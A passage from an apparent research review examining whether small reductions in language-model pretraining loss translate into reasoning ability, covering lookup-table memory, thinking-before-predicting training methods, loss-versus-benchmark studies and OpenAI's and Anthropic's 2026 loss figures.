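Looping thus helped a network combine stored facts but did not increase the number it could store. In related work cited by *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), Kohli and colleagues found that the number of loops a model needed rose in steps as the chain of facts got longer.

### Moving facts into a lookup table

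The DeepSeek team tried the opposite change, giving a network a way to store and retrieve familiar phrases with little computation. At each position, their module, Engram, uses the last two or three tokens to look up a learned vector in a very large table. It then adds the vector to the network's internal state, with less weight if the vector doesn't fit the context. The lookup takes the same amount of computation however large the table is.

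Cheng and colleagues made a second model by replacing 17 of the 72 experts in each layer of their mixture-of-experts model with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they kept the total number of parameters, the computation per token and the training text the same. In a third model, they enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters.

| | Experts only | With a table | With a larger table |
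|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in billions | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Loss in nats | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

Adding the first table raised the TriviaQA score by 1.9 points, BIG-Bench Hard by 5.0 and HumanEval by 3.0, which suggests that a better memory helps with more than facts. Enlarging the table lowered the loss by another 0.012 nats, as much as adding it had, but MATH did not improve and HumanEval fell. The two equal reductions in loss therefore had quite different effects on the tests, though Cheng and colleagues think the larger table needed more training.

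They attribute the gains in reasoning to the table freeing some of the network's layers for other work. An ordinary model may use its first six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person and not to the country or the title. A model with the table can look up much of this at once. As evidence, they found that the internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it. On this account, recall and reasoning compete for layers as well as for parameters, so recalling facts with fewer layers leaves more of the network for reasoning.

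The table could not replace the rest of the network. In smaller experiments, the loss was lowest when about three quarters of the spare capacity, or slightly more, went to experts and the remainder went to the table.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept only 29 percent of its original score on TriviaQA, but between 81 and 93 percent on tests of reading comprehension. This suggests that many facts were in the table or depended on it. The result doesn't show how much reasoning also depended on the table, because the team concentrated on these two kinds of test. The network had never trained without the table, so they expected results on tasks that mix several abilities to be too noisy.

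One comparison matched the models' loss by using a copy of the Engram model from slightly earlier in training. After identical further training on long texts, this copy scored 87.2 percent at tracking the values of variables through a long text, compared with 77.0 percent for the model without a table.

### Reasoning that needs facts

Supporters of the 2020 argument can reply that reasoning draws on stored knowledge, so parameters that store facts can still help a model reason. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", a model must recall A's instructor, then that person's teacher. More storage helps with questions like this even if the model combines facts in the same way as before. If it recalls each fact correctly 80 percent of the time, it can complete a chain of three facts about 51 percent of the time. If it recalls each fact correctly 90 percent of the time, that rises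 to about 73 percent.

This makes test scores hard to interpret. A larger model may do better on a reasoning test only because it knows more, and a pruned model may fail one because a single fact is missing. Methods also take up space, because a model has to store a theorem or a standard trick for solving an equation before it can use it, and someone who has memorized many of them will seem to reason better. Looped models do well on Mano partly because the task needs so few facts, whereas research mathematics needs a great many.

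Reasoning still improved with scale in these experiments. Among the ordinary models that Saunshi and colleagues trained, scores on word problems rose from 9.7 percent with 4 layers to 29.3 percent with 24. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models that used more parameters on each token reached better results in mathematics before adding experts began to hurt. Developers usually increase parameters, layers and training text together, but the trade-offs in these studies appear when researchers hold some of them fixed. A fall of a hundredth of a nat in loss may therefore improve reasoning more when it comes from extra depth or data than from extra storage.

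## Letting a model think before it predicts

Besides looping its layers, a model can do more computation by writing text before it predicts. Before predicting the year that follows "Einstein, born in 1879, turned 26 in", it could write a hidden note such as "1879 plus 26 is 1905". If much of the remaining loss comes from inference that a model can't finish in one pass through its layers, such notes should lower the loss, mainly on tokens that require that inference, like the year in this example.

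### Measuring what a thought is worth

The gain from a thought c, written before the model sees the next token x_t, is

$$G_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The reduction in loss is the average of G_t over all the tokens in a text. In this invented example, a model reads 1,000 tokens of mathematics. The hardest tenth, in the last three rows, is the 100 tokens the model was least certain about beforehand.

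| Tokens | Probability without a thought | Probability with a thought | Gain on each (nats) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy tokens | 0.600 | 0.597 | −0.005 | −4.5 |
| 20 inference tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 32.2 |
| 40 names and numbers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 free choices of wording | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking first reduces the loss by 0.028 nats per token over the whole text, 0.32 over the hardest tenth and 1.61 on the inference tokens. The whole-text reduction is slightly less than the refitted scaling law predicts from doubling both the parameters and the data of a model like Chinchilla. A thought that distracts the model very slightly on each easy token cancels a seventh of the benefit.

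Defining the hardest tenth of tokens as those with the highest loss can make a worse predictor look better. Suppose the next word is A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent of the time, and a model assigns exactly these probabilities. The tokens with the highest loss are then all the Bs. A second model that gives B a probability of 20 percent has a loss 0.69 nats lower on each B, although its average loss over all tokens is 0.04 nats higher. Sorting tokens by how uncertain the model's prediction is, without using the actual next word, avoids this problem.

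### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a model to write such thoughts while reading ordinary text. Earlier methods had relied on sets of questions with known answers. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and continued its training on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, in three steps:

1. After every token, the model writes several short thoughts between two special markers. A modified attention pattern lets it write the thoughts for all positions in a passage at the same time.
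2. A small additional network compares the model's internal state with and without the thought and decides how much weight to give each prediction. Early thoughts are useless and would otherwise damage the predictions.
3. The training algorithm checks how probable each thought makes the next few real tokens. It then reinforces the thoughts that do better than the average for that position.

The model never trained on the test questions. When it had to answer without writing out a solution, its score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts brought larger gains.

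Thinking had a much less impressive effect on loss. Zelikman and colleagues found little improvement on average, because thinking helped a small fraction of hard tokens a great deal but left most tokens unaffected. They had expected this, and had chosen technical pages because they thought more of the tokens there would benefit.

Thinking improved predictions of tokens that included the names of theorems and the beginnings of steps in a proof. In a passage about magnesium nitride, starting to write out the chemical equation in a thought helped the model predict that the text would mention heating the metal. That looks at least as much like recall as inference. Thinking can help a model recall a stored fact, so a token that becomes easier to predict after thinking doesn't necessarily require inference.

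The method takes a lot of compute, since with 16-token thoughts the model generates more than 16 tokens for each token it reads. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid this extra compute by training the model in stages until it can predict without writing any thoughts.

### Thinking at length about uncertain tokens

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model already trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their training text was OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They used a smaller model to find tokens that were hard to predict, and trained the main model only on those. For each of these tokens, the main model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess. Guesses that matched the text received a reward of 1, and all others received 0.

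The table gives the percentage of tokens guessed correctly in 200 held-out samples. The groups overlap, since each includes the ones below it.

| Uncertainty (entropy) | Predicting directly | Thinking, before this training | Thinking, after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 41.6 | 3.3 | 45.1 |
| Above 1.0 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 33.6 |
| Above 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.4 | 23.8 |

Before the training, thinking made the model almost useless at this task, even though the model was good at solving problems. Afterwards, thinking beat direct prediction by 3 to 4 percentage points, which removed 6 percent of the errors in the broadest group and 4 percent in the most uncertain one. If uncertainty mainly reflected unfinished inference, we would expect thinking to help most where the model was most uncertain. The small gain there suggests that many of these tokens depend on how the writer happened to phrase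 something, though some may require inference that the model still couldn't manage.

Dong and colleagues published a sample thought that supports this reading. The model is predicting the next word in an explanation of how to calculate the length of a vector, after a phrase like "we can go over some". The thought is about whether "examples", "steps" or "methods" is most common in teaching materials. This is a sensible way to guess the next word, but it involves no mathematics.

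The improvement is hard to convert into nats for two reasons. First, the model that predicted directly didn't get the extra training on OmniMATH, so part of the difference may come from familiarity with how OmniMATH solutions are written. Second, accuracy counts only the final guess, while loss depends on the probability the model gives the right token. A model that thinks, picks one word and becomes almost certain of it could be right more often and still have a higher loss.

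The main run produced about two million thoughts, each up to roughly 8,000 tokens long. With thinking, the 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted directly. The larger model uses a little over twice as much compute per token, while a long thought can multiply compute by thousands, so thinking is a very inefficient way to predict text. The researchers were more interested in how the training affected reasoning, and the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent.

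Related methods differ mainly in what the model predicts. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also reserves thinking for selected uncertain tokens, but adds ordinary next-token training on the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model reasons about the next segment of text, so the choice of any one word matters less.

### Rewarding information gain

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), developed at NVIDIA, uses the gain G_t itself as the reward. The probability without a thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model. A thought that raises the right token's probability from 1 to 10 percent receives a reward of 2.3 nats, even if the model's best guess is still wrong. Dong and colleagues' method would usually give such a thought no reward.

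On average, this reward equals the reduction in loss from using one thought. A model could lower its loss further by combining the predictions from several thoughts. If the correct token has probability 0.8 after one thought and 0.1 after another, the average loss is 1.26 nats. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.45, which corresponds to a loss of 0.80 nats.

The researchers picked one token at random from each document and had the model write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each before predicting it. When they compared different training texts, a run covered 170 million tokens of text, but they rewarded predictions on only about 100,000 of them. The run took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, or nearly 60,000 tokens for each rewarded prediction.

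The scores below are averages over tests of mathematics and science for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Further training | Text | Input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34.2% |
| Ordinary | Mixed reasoning data | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Ordinary | Mixed reasoning data | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| With thoughts | Mixed reasoning data | 170 million | 43.4% |
| With thoughts | Mathematics textbooks | 170 million | 41.6% |
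| With thoughts | Web crawl | 170 million | 42.1% |

At equal compute, training with thoughts raised test scores by 5 points over ordinary training. The web text was about as useful as the mathematics textbooks, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe it as question-and-answer pairs from web pages. That makes it more like a test than most of the web is, so the result may not show that ordinary pages contain plenty of reasoning to learn from. A higher test score also doesn't measure how much the thoughts reduced the loss, because the model may simply have learned to think before answering.

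Results from a larger model suggest that this explains much of the improvement. The method raised the average score of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 from 42.8 to 61.3 percent. After both versions went through the same post-training, which included worked solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. The ordinary model apparently learned from post-training most of what the other had learned from the thoughts.

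Thoughts also had to be long. With a limit of 64 tokens, the smaller model scored 11.5 percent, far below its score before training, perhaps because it had learned to stop too soon. It scored 38.9 percent with 1,024 tokens and 42.2 percent with 2,048, but raising the limit to 4,096 made almost no difference. Quiet-STaR's thoughts may therefore have been too short for much reasoning.

More recent work applies similar rewards to answers instead of running text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a chain of reasoning by the log-probability the model then gives to a reference answer, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several variants.

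### Thoughts written with hindsight

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treated published text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lead to each chunk of a document, then trained TinyLlama on the text and these thoughts together. The raw text was 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, and the thoughts added 2.3 tokens for each original one. Every run used 8 billion training tokens, repeating data where necessary.

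| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with the right chunks | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Most of the improvement on MATH remained when the thoughts were paired with unrelated text, so it came largely from training on a lot of clearly written reasoning. Pairing thoughts with the right text mattered much more on GSM8K.

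Because GPT-4o-mini had seen the text it was explaining, the ordinary gain formula would be misleading here. A thought that simply repeated the next sentence would make that sentence almost certain. To avoid this, Ruan and colleagues used a bound that charges for the thought:

$$-\log p(X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim q}\left[-\log p(X \mid Z) - \log p(Z) + \log q(Z \mid X)\right]$$

X is the chunk of text, Z is the thought, p is the model predicting from earlier text, and q is the model that is given X. Suppose X is a sentence with a loss of 40 nats without a thought and 15 with one. Z has a loss of 60 nats under p, but only 30 under q. The bound is 15 + 60 − 30 = 45 nats, which is above the original 40, so it shows no saving from the thought. If Z had a loss of 50 nats under p, the bound would be 35 nats, a saving of at least 5.

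In a second experiment, TinyLlama learned from a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. It wrote four candidates for each chunk. The researchers favoured those that explained the text well without being hard to predict, and trained the next version of the model on the selected thoughts. Both this bound and the MATH scores improved over at least three rounds, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on copying a stronger model. This is some of the better evidence that inferred thoughts can lower loss, but the text was mathematical, and the thoughts supplied missing facts as well as reasoning.

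*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used general web pages as well as mathematical ones. A larger model inserted thoughts into the pages, and Llama-3-8B trained on the result. Reinforcement learning then trained Llama to think and write a continuation, which another model compared with the real one. After 11 billion training tokens, Llama's average score on five math and science tests had risen from 4.8 to 33.9 percent. Training on nearly as many tokens of the raw pages raised it to only 10.0 percent.

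Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, gained almost nothing. Its individual scores average 59.0 percent before the training and 59.5 percent after. The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match the individual scores. Llama's very low starting score suggests that it mostly had to learn how to work through a problem in writing, whereas Qwen could already do so. Also, the reward was based on whether two continuations were judged to match, not on loss.

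*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) is further from the original question because it puts the thoughts after the document. There, they can't help the model predict the document, so any benefit has to come from learning to produce the thoughts.

### Web pages, fiction and mathematics

The available evidence suggests that thinking removes little of the average loss on ordinary text and mostly helps with a small minority of tokens. Quiet-STaR provides the most direct evidence, though its text was unusually technical. Fiction should be a good test, since Sutskever's example was a detective novel. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about a story and planned its next chapter. Before any training on this task, the plans made the chapter's perplexity 0.06 percent worse on average, which adds less than a thousandth of a nat per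 token to the loss. The researchers then trained the model to write more useful plans, so this figure reflects weak thoughts rather than the most that thinking could achieve.

The gain may be larger on mathematics, but the evidence is indirect. When Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral on general web pages from C4, its GSM8K score rose by 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 after training on mathematical pages. Its CommonsenseQA score rose by 6.3 points, compared with 10.9. This fits the idea that mathematical pages offer more opportunities for useful thought. But these are test scores after training, and in the NVIDIA experiments web text did at least as well as textbooks. A direct answer would require measuring G_t with the same model on both kinds of text, using thoughts of the same length.

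A small average gain from thinking is evidence against the share claim but doesn't refute it. A model of Chinchilla's size has a total loss of nearly 2 nats per token, of which only about 0.16 is still reducible under the refitted law. If thinking removed only 0.03 nats per token, that would be about a fifth of the reducible loss. A small average gain is weaker evidence against the value claim, because thinking can help mostly on a few difficult tokens and barely change the average.

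The comparison with reducible loss is only approximate. Researchers fitted that law to models that predict immediately, so thinking may also remove some of the loss counted as irreducible, as Finzi and colleagues' argument implies. However, Zelikman and colleagues note that thinking doesn't help a model whose probabilities are already optimal.

### Reasoning, recall and extra computation

Thinking can't supply a fact that a model has never stored, though it can narrow the options. Suppose a model hasn't stored Elvis Presley's birthplace and gives "Tupelo" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9 nats. It might reason that a singer with that accent and musical background probably came from the American South, and raise the probability to one in 200, which removes 1.6 nats. The other 5.3 will remain until the model learns the fact or finds it in its context.

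Researchers could separate these parts by giving a model the same aids as the human readers in the labeling test. They would score each token with no help, with a thought, with a relevant reference passage, and with both. A gain from a thought alone would mean that the model had either completed an inference or retrieved something it already knew. Some predictions would improve only with both aids, such as the answer to a question that requires combining two facts from the passage.

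Even a gain from thought alone might not come from the words in the thought, because each extra token also gives the network another pass through its layers. An earlier study tested this by inserting pause tokens, which add computation but have no content, into a pretrained model's text. After fine-tuning, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 26.9 to 28.8 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell. Quiet-STaR improved accuracy on GSM8K, and it improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA by more than pause tokens did. The content of its thoughts therefore probably mattered, although the two studies used different models and training.

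Computation without words can help more when a model uses it from the start of pretraining. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) lets a model add parallel streams of hidden computation. Its models had lower perplexity on web text and scientific papers than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation, but they had no advantage on a test of grammar. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) uses more passes for difficult tokens. Such gains may reflect hidden inference, better recall or a more effective network. Researchers could test how much the content of written thoughts matters by replacing each one with a thought of equal length from another passage and measuring how much of the gain remains.

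Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model could write better thoughts and complete inferences that these could not. It would also complete more inferences without writing anything, leaving less for a thought to add, so the gain from thinking could grow or shrink as models improve.

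## What lower loss has bought on hard tasks

If the value claim is right, small late reductions in loss should bring large gains on hard problems. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing models' losses with their test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, so researchers can now make this comparison for some of the leading models too.

### Tasks that stay at chance

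In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, testing each on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the tasks, including TriviaQA, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the exam-question sets MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese). On these, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then improved steadily.

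Model size made no visible difference to scores at a given loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got the same scores once their losses matched, and nearly all the published results for Meta's LLaMA models fit this pattern.

This is roughly what the value claim predicts. TriviaQA scores were almost linear in loss (correlation −0.994), so each 0.01-nat reduction added about as many correct answers late in training as early on. Below 2.2 nats, the same reduction also improved performance in mathematics.

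A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. With unlimited training data, the fitted scaling law can be solved for the number of parameters at which a model reaches a loss of η:

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give these sizes for four invented thresholds.

| Task starts to improve at a loss of | Parameters needed |
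|---|---|
| 2.00 nats | 7 billion |
| 1.95 nats | 17 billion |
| 1.90 nats | 67 billion |
| 1.85 nats | 960 billion |

The last step of 0.05 nats takes 14 times the parameters, while the first takes two and a half times. Abilities with thresholds near the floor would therefore be very expensive to reach by scale alone. (The figure of 2.2 doesn't belong on this scale, because it depends on the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. They also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds.)

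### Gradual progress that looks sudden

A score can stay near zero while a model is getting better. In Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple fitted benchmark accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side.

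| Compute | −log Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

A chart of this model's accuracy would look flat at first and then rise quickly, though the model follows one smooth law throughout. The Apple team's fits predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the runs they were fitted to, with an average error of two percentage points. The error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. But the fits excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so they can't show whether there is a real threshold in that range.

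Du and colleagues anticipated this objection and measured the probability that their models gave to the right answer, which can rise before accuracy does. That probability stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. But they measured it only for the two sets of exam questions, not for GSM8K, which is the better test of inference. GSM8K scores require a whole worked solution to come out right, so compounding small errors could explain why they start to improve late.

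The format of the questions may explain part of the late start on MMLU. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues compared ways of scoring the same questions. When models had to choose a letter, scale explained only 28 percent of the variation in loss on the answers. When they scored the label together with the full text of the answer, scale explained 61 percent, and the best accuracy was nearly unchanged. They concluded that MMLU improves smoothly if the format is suitable. Format probably doesn't explain all of the late start, because Du and colleagues found that RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. They attribute the difference between the two tests to difficulty.

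### How much a given drop in loss is worth

The models in that experiment all trained on the same mixture of text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what happens when the text changes. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured two losses for each, one on general text and one on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

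where each E is the floor for that kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The exponent κ determines whether late improvements are worth more than early ones. In this example, K is 1 and the loss on general text falls by 0.1 nats twice, first far from its floor and then close to it.

| κ | Test gain when the distance to the floor falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | Test gain when it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 |
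|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

An exponent below 1 on hard tasks would support the value claim, but the claim could hold without one, because accuracy can rise steeply while the loss on answers falls at a steady rate.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied what moves the curve. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it somewhat. Replacing the transformer with Mamba made little difference, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost none. Two models with the same loss on web pages can therefore differ considerably on a test if they were trained on different text, which fits the argument that developers can make an ability appear earlier by choosing the text.

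The finding about architecture seems to conflict with the result that looped models reasoned better than ordinary ones at equal loss. But none of the models here was looped, and the ten tests covered common sense, school science and general exam questions, with no separate test of multi-step arithmetic or programming. A falling loss on correct answers also didn't guarantee useful ability. One Mamba model never beat chance on two of the tests, although its loss on the correct answers followed the law as well there as on the other tests.

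### How often scores follow loss

Loss does not appear to be a dependable guide to ability on specific tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39 percent) showed scores improving along a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

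The 39 percent measures predictability, so lower loss may still have helped on the other 61 percent. A sudden jump counts as irregular under this definition, but supporters of the value claim expect such jumps on hard tasks. Some irregular results may also come from the test setup. CommonsenseQA scores rose and then fell in one study but improved cleanly in another with a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models whose losses were too close together.

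The text used to measure loss mattered as well. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they plotted scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, against loss on C4, both groups fell on the same curve. When they used loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On a test of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better. OpenAI's published losses are all for computer code, so comparisons based on them might also look different with other text.

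### Gains in different subjects

The value claim also implies that scores should rise more on reasoning tests than on recall tests as loss gets low. Held and colleagues measured something close to this by tracking the ratio between losses in different subjects across 255 models. If one subject's loss falls faster than another's, the ratio changes as a power of compute.

Loss on MMLU answers fell more in the humanities than in science and mathematics. In models trained on a mixture of web pages and rewritten text, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss from 3.16 to 1.61 bits per byte in the humanities, which include law and philosophy, and from 2.45 to 1.56 in science and mathematics. The gap between the two subject groups also narrowed in models trained on the two other text collections.

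That is weak evidence against the value claim. A legal question can take more inference than one about a chemical compound's name, and the subjects differed in how much relevant text the models had seen. Exposure clearly mattered for varieties of English. Compared with American English, models improved faster on Canadian writing and more slowly on Nigerian and Sri Lankan writing, and the rate was closely related to the number of English speakers online in each country. Even the largest model used only about 10²⁰ operations, less than a five-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, so the results describe early reductions in loss.

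### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. The model had gone through ordinary post-training but not the reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before answering, so it is the best public example of a big step in pretraining. OpenAI's announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason.

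| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, performance did not clearly improve more on facts than on reasoning. Scores rose by 24 points on the factual questions, 18 on science and 27 on mathematics. Percentage points are hard to compare when the starting levels differ so much, but the odds of a correct answer followed a similar pattern, rising 2.7-fold on facts, 2.2-fold on science and 5.7-fold on mathematics. The mathematics figure is the least certain, because the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the improvement was about eight problems.

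The accompanying fall in loss was small. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its internal code, where GPT-4o scored about 0.904 nats per token and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose by less than 3 percent, while the number of competition problems solved nearly quadrupled. This fits the value claim well, though some of the gain may have other causes. OpenAI may also have improved the post-training, and loss on code is only a rough guide to loss on mathematics.

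The o3-mini column shows how large an effect a different kind of training could have. That model recalled far fewer facts than GPT-4o but solved more than twice as many competition problems as GPT-4.5.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless considers pretraining the main source of ability. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes most other methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can use a model to store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on it. At the losses above, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up 163 kilobytes with GPT-4o and 158 with GPT-4.5. On this view, a model can save those five kilobytes only by finding regularities that the previous model missed, which later training can then put to use.

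### Better models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with the company's loss curve and several reservations. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but said it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures he used to support this.

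| Model | Loss in nats | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by estimating each model's strength and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

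GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and their scores rose by a smaller amount, from 130 to 133 to 140.

The timing also makes it hard to credit lower loss alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was hardly moving then. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until early 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little in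 loss from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from training after pretraining.

That conclusion depends on the measurements being comparable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the published figures don't correct for this, loss could have improved somewhat even where it appears flat. The test set was also small. Both problems weaken comparisons between distant models more than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1. Those two have identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model.

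### The fall in loss during 2026

Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, seven times as fast as before. Pachocki links specific loss levels to specific abilities, according to a German account of the post, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What arrived with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
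| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful written reasoning, on which reasoning models could build |
| below 0.8 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

Pachocki recalls that as soon as OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. This is the strongest evidence from a current model for the value claim. OpenAI already had reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, but it began getting many solutions only with the better base model.

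This evidence is still observational. OpenAI must have repeated the later training for the new model, and probably improved it. The drop from GPT-4.5 to a loss of 0.76 was also not especially small, at 0.116 nats, or about four times the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The table matches abilities to losses after the fact. Pachocki expects further important abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

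Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows where the floor is. He notes that if it is close, small improvements in loss could correspond to large jumps in ability. This is the original value claim, and we can't confirm it from these figures without an estimate of the floor for this code.

The faster decline also doesn't show that developers are simply training much larger models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, and suggests that some gains in pretraining come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. More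 code in the training mix would lower the loss on a code test set without necessarily making the model better at anything else.

### What reinforcement learning needs from a base model

Lower loss and later training may also depend on each other. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did on successful attempts, so it works only if some attempts succeed. A better base model should help by succeeding more often.

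Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem during training.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

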